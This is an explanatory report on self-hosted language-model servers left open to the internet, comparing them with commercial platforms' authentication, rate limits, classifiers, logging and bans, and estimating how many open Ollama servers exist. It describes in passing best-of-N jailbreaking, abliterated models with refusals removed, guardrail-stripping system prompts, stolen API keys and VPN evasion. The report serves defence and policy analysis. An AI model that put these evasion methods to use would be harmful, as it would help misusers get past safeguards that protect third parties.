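# Controls missing from exposed self-hosted AI model servers, and who could restore them

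## What a self-hosted model server is and who is responsible for it

A model server is a program that loads a language model and answers requests for text over a network. It is self-hosted when the people who want to use the model also run the server, on a machine they own or rent. Whoever runs the server is its operator. Most people instead use language models through a commercial platform, where a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model on its own machines for account holders. The platform can check who is making a request before serving it (authentication), cap how much one user consumes in a given time (a rate limit), examine requests and answers for signs of misuse (abuse detection), and cut off service quickly (a kill switch).

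A self-hosted server has these four controls only if somebody adds them. Their absence hardly matters on a laptop that no other machine can reach, but it matters a good deal on a server that the whole internet can reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study conducted with Censys, reports about 175,000 such exposed servers observed over 293 days.

### Open weights, and why people run models themselves

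Self-hosting depends on open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted and that determine how the model continues a text. A model is open-weight if the organisation that made it (the model publisher) lets anyone download its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a stricter test, which requires the publisher to supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. With a closed model, users see only the text they enter and the text they get back, and not the processing in between, which may involve several models and other steps. Open-weight is also a weaker condition than open-source. Most publishers of open models release the weights but not the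 training code and data, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

People copy, compress and retrain downloaded weights, and build them into products the publisher never sees. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, states that if attackers retrain the models to do harm, OpenAI can neither add further protections nor revoke access. It also warns that some developers would need to add safeguards to match the protections OpenAI builds into its paid services. Some of the good behaviour that customers attribute to a model comes from the platform around it, which is not included in the download.

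People accept this for ordinary reasons, most obviously privacy. Ollama, the maker of a popular free model server of the same name, states that it does not see prompts or data when a user runs a model locally. IBM's *Tool Calling with Ollama* adds that the user needs no account and does not have to rely on an outside service. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) attributes the trend to lower operating costs, privacy and control. Self-hosters also give up little in quality. As of April 2026, the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5's score of 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was within one percentage point of the best closed model's, according to *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026).

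For researchers, open weights can be close to a requirement. With the weights, they can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, while a closed chat interface returns only finished text. They can also run the same file again years later. NCI Frederick's *Using Ollama as an LLM endpoint on FRCE* gives scientists at a US government cancer research centre a script for starting a model server on the centre's shared computers. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from CFG, a European think tank worried about misuse, still credits open weights with giving startups, educators and governments tools they couldn't otherwise get, and with letting independent researchers stress-test the models.

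The lack of platform controls becomes a problem only when more people can reach the server than the operator meant to serve. A scientist who is the only user of a server has no need to authenticate users or limit their usage, and may not want an outside company reading the prompts.

### How a request reaches the server

Ollama makes a convenient example because its rules are short. In the sample request that Ollama gives to new users, a program on the operator's machine sends a few lines of text to `localhost:11434/api/generate`. That destination has three parts:

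- `localhost` is the address. It is another name for 127.0.0.1, which on every computer means "this same machine".
- `11434` is the port, a number that tells the machine which of its running programs should receive the request.
- `/api/generate` is the endpoint, the place at which the server accepts one particular kind of request.

The request contains a model's name and a prompt ("Why is the sky blue?"). The server loads that model's weights into memory unless they are already there, runs the prompt through the model, and sends the answer back piece by piece as the model produces it. By default, the weights then stay in memory for five minutes in case another request follows.

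Who can do this depends on the addresses at which the server program accepts connections. Setting those addresses is called binding. Ollama binds to 127.0.0.1 unless the operator changes a setting named `OLLAMA_HOST`, so a fresh installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. If the operator sets the address to 0.0.0.0, the program accepts connections on every network the machine is on. A desktop behind a home router usually becomes available only to the household, because the router drops connections from outside. A rented server often has a public address, and without a firewall the same setting makes it an exposed server, meaning one that is reachable from the whole internet.

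Operators make the change for ordinary reasons. The NCI Frederick script does it so that a scientist's programs can reach the model from another machine. Kube Agentic Networking's *Connecting the adk-agent to Ollama on Linux* recommends it to developers whose software runs in an isolated container and cannot otherwise reach the model server running alongside it.

Changing the address does not add a login. Ollama states that its local interface requires no authentication, and in its published specification for programmers, the field for general security requirements is an empty list. The help page explains how to expose the server on a network in three sentences, none of which mentions a password. An Ollama server exposed in this way is therefore also an open server, one that accepts anyone's requests without a credential, unless the operator has put some access control in front of it.

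### What a caller can ask for

A customer of a commercial platform can do little besides send prompts, whereas an Ollama server gives every caller the same access as its owner. The table groups the endpoints as Elzer and colleagues do, with the management requests split by effect.

| Kind of request | Endpoints | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information | `/api/version`, `/api/tags`, `/api/ps`, `/api/show` | Report the software version, the installed models, the models now in memory, and the details of one model |
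| Use of a model | `/api/generate`, `/api/chat`, `/api/embed` | Answer a prompt, continue a conversation, or turn text into numbers for search |
| Adding models | `/api/pull`, `/api/create`, `/api/copy` | Download a model, make a new one from an existing one, or duplicate one |
| Publishing models | `/api/push` | Upload a model to a registry |
| Deleting models | `/api/delete` | Remove a model from the machine |

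Management requests are as short as requests for text. To delete a model, a caller sends one line with the model's name, and Ollama's example of this request contains no credential. The request that creates a model can include a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before anything a user writes. A caller who can reach the port can therefore change the model that the operator's own staff will later use.

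Many models also support tool calling, in which the model's answer names a function to run, such as one that reads a file or queries a database. A bad answer is then more serious because it can lead to an action. In the examples in Ollama's *Tool calling*, the calling program sends a list of available functions with the prompt, the model returns the name of one with its arguments, and the calling program runs it and sends back the result. Spring's *Function Calling*, a guide for Java programmers, confirms that the Ollama interface does not call the function directly.

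SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the hosts it observed advertise tool calling, and it rates tool-enabled servers without proper authentication as the most severe risk it found. Advertising tool calling shows that an installed model supports it, but not that the operator has connected the model to any files or accounts. A stranger who sends tool definitions to an Ollama server with no other application attached has to run those tools on their own machine. The severe risk arises when the operator has also exposed an application that runs the tools the model calls, and the 48% figure is at best an upper limit on how often that happens among these hosts.

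### The four parties who could impose controls

The first, the operator, has by far the most power over a given server. The operator chooses its address, firewall and model, and can place a program in front of it to check requests. The others can make changes on that machine only if the operator consents or isn't paying attention.

The software maker has a role when servers are exposed through inattention, since most operators keep the default settings. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, a 2026 post by LeakIX, a service that looks for exposed systems, holds the maker responsible. It argues that typical Ollama users are developers, researchers and hobbyists who set 0.0.0.0 because they need access from a second machine, that they will never configure a separate login program, and that blaming them for this is absurd. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) likewise lists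 enthusiasts and small firms among those who self-host, and faults insecure default settings across the free software they rely on.

The complaint applies only partly to Ollama, because its default address is the safe one. But Ollama doesn't require a credential once the operator opens it to other machines. The company requires a key for its own cloud service and lets users revoke it. It is arguable whether a program designed for one person at one desk should have the same controls, but LeakIX seems right that most people who open the address won't build a login themselves.

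The hosting provider is the company that rents out the machine or network connection. SentinelLABS notes that a cloud company can disable a customer's machine, revoke its credentials or block its traffic, but that these options often do not exist for home connections and small rented servers.

The model publisher has most of its influence before release, when it decides whether to release the weights, which requests to train the model to refuse, and what terms to attach. After release, it has little influence except through those terms, and the paper on model cards finds that publishers' use policies are often missing or non-binding and that licences frequently contradict them. The trained refusals remain in the released file, but anyone who has the file can remove them. Elzer and colleagues describe "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited so that the model stops refusing but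 keeps its other abilities.

### Strangers and misusing operators

How much any of these parties can achieve depends on who is doing the misusing, and there are two quite different cases.

Suppose a small firm sets up a model server for its staff and opens it to the internet, and somebody abroad finds it and starts generating spam. That person is a stranger, meaning someone who uses the server without the operator's permission. The firm pays for the electricity and hardware that the stranger uses. It may pay more if it has signed in to Ollama's cloud service, because its server authenticates requests for cloud models on the firm's behalf, so the stranger's requests could go out on the firm's account. The firm wants to keep the stranger out and has the means to do so, since the stranger can reach the model only over the network, where the firm can add controls.

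Now suppose the spammer downloads the same model and runs it on their own computer. The spammer is then a misusing operator, someone who runs their own server for harmful ends. They hold the machine, the weights and every password. They will not install abuse detection against themselves, and they could switch off any that came with the software. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that control mechanisms cannot constrain an open-weight model's inputs and outputs, because malicious users can access the model directly. This is true only of people who hold the weights, and controls can still work against strangers who have just the server's network address.

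The four controls also differ in whom they protect. Authentication and rate limits mainly protect the operator, by keeping strangers out and stopping any one user from exhausting the machine's capacity. Abuse detection mainly protects third parties, such as people who would receive spam, though it also benefits an operator who shares a server with many users. Whom a kill switch protects depends on its reach. Shutting down one server or cutting off one user protects the operator and anyone that user was harming. A switch that disabled every copy of a model would protect third parties from operators who misuse it, but no one holds such a switch for open-weight models.

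Third parties benefit when an operator locks strangers out, but less than the operator does, because a stranger can download the same weights and misuse the model on their own machine. They lose access to free hardware, which matters most for bulk work such as spam or phishing and little for someone who needs a few harmful answers from a model that runs on a laptop.

Nobody has a good count of misusing operators. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts whose system prompts explicitly removed safety guardrails, roughly one in 870 of those it observed, and calls this a lower bound because it could see only some prompts. Some of these hosts may not belong to misusing operators. An operator may want an unrestricted model for fiction or security research, or a stranger may have put the prompt there, since an open server lets any caller create models. Strangers do try similar things. Decoy servers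 that Elzer and colleagues ran for 84 days received 501 requests to download abliterated models. A more basic problem is that internet scans miss servers that are closed to the internet, and a competent misusing operator has the same reasons as anyone else to keep a server closed.

This second case is the main reason for a finding of the International AI Safety Report 2026, summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the model is open-weight. Once the weights are released, the hosting provider is the only one of the four parties that can stop an operator who misuses the model and does not cooperate. A person who runs the model offline on a home computer has no hosting provider.

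## What a commercial platform does with each request

Suppose a developer asks a language model to write an email in which a bank tells a customer to confirm a password. The developer might work for a firm that trains its staff to recognise phishing, or might be a criminal. The request can be identical in both cases, so a platform can tell them apart only by knowing who is asking or what else they have asked for. Much of what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do with a request serves to gather that information.

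### Account and key

According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company asks for a phone number when a developer creates a first API key, but not for later keys. It no longer asks for one when somebody opens an account. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with every request and that identifies the account to charge.

Stricter checks apply only to some customers. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, a registration number and official documents. An individual may have to photograph an original government ID and take a selfie, and can do this for only one account or organisation. OpenAI uses these checks to control access to certain products and models, and a developer who fails them keeps their existing access. Anthropic also seems to have introduced identity checks "for a few use cases"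 in spring 2026, according to a copy of its help text in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

So the developer with the phishing request can probably send it without showing anyone an identity document. But the platform can use the developer's key to link everything they do afterwards to an account.

OpenAI sets its limits per organisation and per project, not per user, so it treats a developer whose writing app has ten thousand users as one customer. It advises such customers to set a limit for each of their own users, and to cut off or manually review anyone who exceeds it.

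### Spending and rate limits

The platform then checks whether the account has any allowance left. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three standard tiers, named Start, Build and Scale, with monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. An organisation that reaches its cap gets error messages until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic raises the cap sooner. New customers may begin below all three, in an "Evaluation" tier that Anthropic describes as part of its fraud prevention, and they move up as they build a history of use. OpenAI's paid tiers unlock as a customer's total credit purchases grow, at thresholds that the software vendor Respan puts at $5, $100 and $500.

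Tiers also limit speed. On the Start tier, an organisation can send up to 4,000 requests a minute to the model Claude Fable 5.2 and receive up to 100,000 tokens a minute in response. Platforms count usage in tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words. The Scale tier allows 13,000 requests and 800,000 tokens a minute. The allowance refills continuously rather than at fixed intervals, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may in practice mean one a second.

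If an email takes about 200 tokens, a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute lets a phisher generate 500 emails a minute. The spending cap would eventually stop the phisher, and the lower starting tier would slow them down before that, but limits this high can't be meant to catch someone who writes scam emails at a moderate pace. Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, reduce accidental overspending and share capacity fairly. OpenAI's example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests to overload it.

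Both companies also restrict how fast usage can grow. Anthropic caps an organisation's per-minute usage of a model at its recent peak plus a set increase, up to the rate limit, so an account that has been quiet cannot jump straight to its full limit. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute should increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. These restrictions should slow someone who has stolen the key to a small, quiet account, though neither company presents them as a defence against theft.

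### Classifiers on the prompt and the answer

If the account has allowance left, the platform runs the model and uses other models to check the prompt and the answer. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Foundry service, filters prompts and answers in real time. Its classifiers cover four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grade the severity of what they find. Customers can adjust the severity at which the filter acts, but they need approval to switch it off, even partly. Microsoft considers this only for customers who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme.

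The bank email would probably pass, since it is polite and fits none of the four categories. Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API, the service that connects developers' programs to its Gemini models, gives "dangerous content" as one example of what Google's automated systems look for. That term is broad enough to include phishing, but one email gives a classifier little evidence. Such classifiers also miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones.

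Harmful material is easier to detect when it is already known. Anthropic compares uploaded images with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child-abuse images. In the first half of 2026, such matches produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports it sent to NCMEC, the US clearing house for these cases.

### Logs, and patterns across requests

A classifier that judges one request at a time doesn't require stored data, and Microsoft stores none for filtering. The later steps mostly depend on records. Retention periods vary by company, and often by model and customer contract. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists the longest periods, which apply to conversations its classifiers have flagged.

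| Service | What the company keeps by default to detect misuse | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Logs that may contain prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days; if flagged, up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, accompanying context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
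| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models made by Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Microsoft Foundry | Samples of prompts and answers selected for human review | No figure given |

Microsoft used to state a thirty-day limit on data retention. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025), a question on Microsoft's forum, quotes the limit from an earlier version of the company's privacy page.

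Many business customers can avoid some of this logging. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their prompts and answers out of its logs (called zero data retention). Google Cloud customers with a signed master agreement are exempt by default from the 90-day logging. Under its own zero-retention contracts, Anthropic still keeps the classifiers' results, but it keeps the text only if it needs it to comply with the law or combat misuse.

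Anthropic narrowed that exemption in 2026. Since June 9, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of retention for its most capable class of models on every platform that offers them, with an exception for some organisations that it notifies. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. The attack is easy to recognise from several hundred variations in a row, even though any one of them may look like an oddly worded question. Similarly, a single copy of the bank email could well be training material, but several thousand, in the names of forty banks, are much harder to explain.

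OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also acknowledges that checks that work under zero retention judge each interaction alone, while some misusers probe the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. OpenAI's solution, Private Safety Processing, keeps the stored text on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's but encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems search that text for patterns, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. If it works as described, a company can look for patterns of misuse without its staff reading anyone's prompts, which should interest people who self-host models for privacy.

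Microsoft turns such patterns into a score for each customer. According to its description of abuse monitoring, the score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts.

### Human review, bans and withdrawal

People read only a small part of this material. At Microsoft, another language model usually reviews a sample of the suspicious prompts first, and then employees review them if necessary. Employees can open only prompts that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern, one request at a time and with a manager's approval. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and the reviewer cannot alter the log.

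Sanctions usually start mildly. For the Gemini API, Google may email the customer, temporarily limit their usage, suspend them or, as a last resort, permanently close their access, including to other Google services. Microsoft typically gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. The training firm in the example could then show what its phishing emails are for.

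The company can also withdraw a model or service from everyone at once. OpenAI shut down its Videos API, which customers used to generate video, on September 24, 2026. It could do this because customers had access only to the service and never had a copy of the weights. The shutdown may have been unrelated to misuse, but OpenAI could do the same in response to misuse.

### The same request on an open server

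Now the developer sends the same request to an Ollama server that somebody has left open. The request carries no account or key, so the server can distinguish the developer from its owner's colleagues only by network address.

The later steps are missing too. Nobody charges the stranger, so there is no spending cap, and the only limit on use is what the hardware can produce. No classifier reads the prompt or the answer unless the operator has installed one. The model may refuse some requests if nobody has removed its trained refusals, but it is unlikely to refuse to write a polite email from a bank. Probably nobody is comparing the prompt with earlier ones, and there is no reviewer to consult and no account to suspend. An operator who noticed could block the stranger's address, but the stranger could move to another open server. Nobody can withdraw the model, either. SentinelLABS judges that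 these servers are spread over too many networks and countries for any central action to turn them off.

The platform's controls depend on different things, and an operator can rebuild only those whose requirements they can meet.

| Control | What it needs in order to work | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Identity | Third parties, and the platform against fraud |
| Key | Identity, at least in the form of an account | The account holder and the platform |
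| Spending cap | Identity and a history of spending | The account holder and the platform |
| Limits on rate and growth | Identity and a history of recent use | Other customers and the platform |
| Classifiers on a single request | Sight of content | Third parties, and users whom an answer might harm |
| Analysis across requests | Identity, history and sight of content | Third parties |
| Human review | History and sight of content | Third parties, and customers whom a classifier has wrongly flagged |
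| Warning, suspension or ban | Identity | Third parties and the platform |
| Withdrawal of a model from all users | Sole possession of the weights | Third parties |

An operator can identify users, keep a history of their requests and read the content, since every request passes through the operator's machine. But once a model's weights are public, no operator can be the only one who has it. This also weakens bans, because a banned user can download the model and keep using it.

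### Controls belong to the service

Commercial hosts can also serve open-weight models, which makes nearly every control in the table possible again. Customers need an account, so the host can cap their usage, screen their prompts and ban them. Only withdrawal remains limited, because the host can remove the model from its own service but can't remove copies elsewhere.

Each host decides whether to do these things. Microsoft has evaluated, against its own standards, the models it sells directly. It has not evaluated open models that customers obtain through Foundry from Hugging Face, a public library of models, or from the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, and it tells customers to run their own tests. This is only partial evidence because it concerns evaluation, not monitoring, but it does mean that customers cannot assume Microsoft has checked an open model just because the model is in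 its catalogue.

Closed models are a clearer example, because one company can put different controls around the same weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology, that let Anthropic offer it more widely. On Google Cloud, stricter monitoring applies to recent Claude Opus models only when a customer has turned on a setting for approved cybersecurity work.

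### What the companies catch

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, more than 16 times the 690,000 it banned in the same months of 2025. Users appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, about 11% of those appealed, compared with about 3% a year earlier.

The increase in bans is hard to interpret. Anthropic bans accounts for breaching its terms of service or regional restrictions as well as for harmful use, and the published totals do not separate these. The 11.4 million accounts may also belong to far fewer people, since one bulk seller could have registered thousands. The total could have risen because of more misuse, better detection, or banned users returning under new names. The higher share of successful appeals may mean that Anthropic is making more mistakes, or equally that more people with a good case are appealing.

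Reports on individual campaigns are more informative. OpenAI (2025) counted over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from fake dating apps to espionage. In one, a group that Anthropic connects with Russian state hacking planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic ended the group's access, but only after the attackers had used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The company shares what it learns from such cases with authorities and other companies where it judges that appropriate.

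Account records help in these investigations. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. An open server has no registration details to match. Some leads come from outside the platform. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to investigate a Cambodian network that ran investment and romance scams, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

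### How people get around the controls

Determined users can hide who and where they are. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two influence campaigns that appear to have originated in China, where OpenAI does not offer its models. The people behind them used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI (2025) also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who managed several accounts at once and connected through proxies. Banning one account is a fairly minor setback for a user like this.

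A stolen key is worse, because it lets the thief use another customer's reputation. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters took one victim's AI keys from that victim's software suppliers, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. During that time, the platform's records would have attributed the requests to a legitimate customer, with its history and tier. The platform's caps still apply to a thief, and the company can still examine whatever it has logged and cancel the key. But three weeks is a long time, since in other intrusions the same loose group needed only hours to get from first access to bulk data theft.

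Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes a "relay market" that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. The article does not estimate the market's size, and Lenhard's company, Vectoral, has an interest in the problem because it sells fraud detection to AI providers. Resale would weaken controls that depend on an account's history. A reseller can run many buyers' requests through one account, so that its record no longer describes any one buyer, or spread one buyer's requests over many accounts, so that no single record looks suspicious.

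The amount of misuse that gets past the platforms is unknown, and the companies' reports cannot show it because they count only what the companies found. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. The reports do show that platforms cut off some serious campaigns, which nobody is in a position to do across thousands of open servers.

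OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people OpenAI tracks may use different models at different stages of their work, so a company may see only the part done with its own models. OpenAI found it ironic that the two influence campaigns had used American AI to attack American AI, given that Chinese strategy for such operations emphasises open-weight models run locally. Work done on local models would not appear in any platform's records.

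## Counting the servers that are open to anyone

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from fewer than 8,000 to more than 300,000. Some researchers counted every address where an Ollama server appeared at any point over most of a year, while others counted only the servers that were open on one day. They also differed in how much they checked before calling a server exposed.

### How a scan works

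A scan finds a machine that accepts connections on the right port, identifies the software running there, and then tests whether that software carries out a request sent without a credential.

Scanners find Ollama servers mostly by brute force. They can try Ollama's standard port, 11434, on all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses in IPv4, the older internet address system. This misses servers that have been moved to another port. The internet-scanning company Censys tries all 65,535 ports, and its *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that over a quarter of Ollama servers were not on 11434. Some were on neighbouring ports such as 11435, and others were on random-looking ones such as 31816, which Censys suspects was an attempt to hide them.

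IPv6, the newer internet address system, has far too many addresses to try one by one, so researchers scan selected parts of it. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) looked for model servers on home routers and similar devices and confirmed only a few. It cautions against generalizing to the wider internet, since such devices are unlikely to run language models.

An open port shows only that some program is listening. To identify the program, a scanner looks for specific text in its replies, such as "Ollama is running". Many researchers use a search engine such as Shodan or FOFA, which scans the internet continually and stores the results. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA in April 2025 for 15 programs, using clues such as page titles and port numbers. They found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama.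 When they checked samples by hand, about 2.8% had been misidentified.

Researchers can test whether a server requires a credential by sending it a request without one. A mild test requests the software version or the list of installed models, and a stricter one sends a prompt and waits for text. Few researchers run the stricter test, possibly because it uses someone else's computer without permission, if only for a few seconds.

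Many published figures leave out this last step, which can greatly reduce the count. When Hou and colleagues sent requests to all 155,423 Ollama services, 22,503 returned their version, 7,001 listed their models and 299 responded to a request for text. Some of the rest had probably gone offline since FOFA recorded them. Others may never have been ordinary Ollama servers, because only about 32,000 (a fifth of the total) were on port 11434, where Censys found most Ollama servers five months later.

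The figure of 299 is probably too low, though. Hou and colleagues say they sent only "non-destructive, read-only" requests, and an Ollama server returns an error if a request for text doesn't name a model it has installed. Their response rates also differ widely between versions of the paper. The 2025 preprint, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, reported responses from 309 of 384 sampled Ollama servers (80%). The 2026 version also reports 309 responses, but from a sample of 877 (35%), and the rate falls to 15% after removing generic replies that contained no real information. The test of all 155,423 services, in which about 14% gave a version, is a safer guide than either sample.

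### From 175,108 addresses to a daily count

The best-known figure comes from SentinelLABS and Censys, who recorded 175,108 hosts running Ollama over 293 days, mostly in 2025. A scanner identifies a host by its address, and home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so a desktop that received a new one every week would be counted as about 42 hosts over that period. Machines rented for an afternoon also stay in the total long after they are gone.

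The data fit this explanation. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the hosts, or about 63,000, exactly once. Another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

SentinelLABS does not give a daily count, but its other figures allow a rough estimate:

- It made 7.23 million observations in 293 days, which is about 24,700 a day.
- If the scanners recorded each reachable server about once a day, about 24,700 servers were reachable on an average day.
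- The 23,000 persistent hosts averaged about 240 observations each, which is what daily scans would produce for machines that are online most of the time.

Censys's own count for a single day in September 2025 was 21,100 hosts, which is reasonably close.

Many of those hosts were probably honeypots, decoys set up to record what strangers do to them. Censys found that over half of the hosts were in one Amazon network, and that more than 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more services. At Hetzner, the next largest company on the list, no host offered more than 26. Few real operators would run fifty public services on one machine, so Censys removed every host with more than 45, which left about 10,600. This rule misses decoys that imitate only Ollama, so the number of real servers may have been lower still.

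SentinelLABS does not mention removing decoys. If decoys made up half of its daily total too, about 12,000 of the servers were real. LeakIX counted 12,269 Ollama servers without authentication in February 2026. The close match is partly luck, because LeakIX used its own scanner and may treat decoys differently. Still, it suggests that a cumulative total of 175,108 and a daily total of around 12,000 can describe the same population.

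The most recent count is lower. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026, and that more than half showed signs of intrusion.

### Servers that answer a prompt

Censys also ran the strict test. It sent two questions, "What is your purpose?" and "Could you remind me what your prompt is?", to every model listed on the 10,600 servers. About 1,500 servers, or 14%, answered at least one. One server replied with a verse from the Gospel of John, and many others described a purpose related to mental health, so at least some of these servers had been set up for a particular use.

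Some of the other 86% may also have been unprotected. A server with no login can still fail to answer because it has no model installed, because the model needs more memory than the machine has, or because the scanner timed out. A stranger can get past some of these obstacles, for example by telling the server to download a smaller model. The 1,500 is therefore better read as the minimum number of servers that strangers could have used that day.

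FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports a higher rate, with 31% of more than 5,200 Ollama servers answering a single prompt without authentication. The researchers found their hosts in certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. Servers without a domain name rarely appear in those logs, and about 96% of the Ollama services in Hou and colleagues' data had no domain name. The 31% therefore describes an unusual minority of servers, whose operators had set up a domain and a certificate. Those servers may well be in better working order than most.

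The largest figure in circulation is much harder to reconcile with the other counts. The security company Cyera warned in May 2026 that a flaw in Ollama put more than 300,000 exposed servers at risk, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). That is about 25 times LeakIX's count from three months earlier. The figure is more likely to be a total of addresses collected over a long period, or of entries in a search engine, than the number of servers an attacker could have reached on the day of the warning.

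### Counts that include other AI software

Several of the larger totals include much more than model servers. Ollama makes up just under half of Hou and colleagues' 320,102 services. The rest include 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat page for using a model server, and 24,531 of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that doesn't necessarily involve a language model. These totals also count services, not machines. In one case, 6,206 services under a single domain name shared two addresses.

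The share of copies that respond to requests without a credential also varies by program. Only 7 of the 37,242 copies of Open WebUI responded. Among the other model servers, 319 of 4,234 copies of llama.cpp responded, but only 19 of 6,077 copies of vLLM did. A total for all AI software is therefore a poor measure of how many models a stranger can use.

The same problem affects a September 2026 count by Mysterium VPN. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them with an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the other 98% may still have required a password, because a program can show everyone its login page and ask for a password there, without using HTTP's own authentication. The 98% is therefore at most an upper limit on the share that was open to anyone.

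The broadest count, in Censys's 2026 *State of the Internet* report, found 44 AI-related products at 267,915 addresses in July 2026, according to *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). Of these, 113,926 belonged to n8n, a program that automates tasks by connecting AI agents to other services. More than 54,000 were control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run themselves, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). These two products make up over 60% of the total, and neither is a model server. They may be more dangerous to expose than Ollama, since n8n stores credentials for the services it connects to, but strangers who want a free model would usually not look for them.

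The choice of figure depends on the question:

| Question | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At how many addresses did an Ollama server appear during most of a year? | 175,108 | SentinelLABS, 293 days |
| How many of those addresses kept reappearing? | About 23,000 | SentinelLABS, the same period |
| How many Ollama servers are exposed at one time, without the obvious decoys? | About 10,600 | Censys, September 2025 |
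| How many Ollama servers require no authentication? | 12,269, and later 7,675 | LeakIX, February 2026; Rapid7, in Cornelißen, November 2026 |
| How many servers answered a stranger's prompt? | About 1,500, a minimum | Censys, September 2025 |
| How many addresses expose AI software of any kind? | 267,915 | Censys, in Pogorelec, July 2026 |

### What the servers run

The models on these servers are mostly small. SentinelLABS found that Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every count it used. The most common size range was 8 to 14 billion parameters (individual weights), found on 26% of hosts. Models with 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion parameters were almost as common. A typical host had two or three models, but 1.46% of hosts had 20 or more.

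Most of the models are also compressed. Publishers often release weights at 16 bits each, and operators can use versions rounded to fewer bits, a process called quantization. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the formats it saw were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 4 at 4 bits. Compressed formats store some extra information, so they need slightly more memory than this. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Hou and colleagues found on an open server took up 4.9 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Rounding to 4 bits usually makes a model less accurate, though often not by much.

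Censys's measurements of the models that were running agree with this. About 76% were 5 gigabytes or smaller, 87% were 10 or smaller, and only about 0.35% were larger than 100. The open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones tend to have hundreds of billions of parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 200 billion needs at least 100 gigabytes, so very few of these servers were running a model of that kind.

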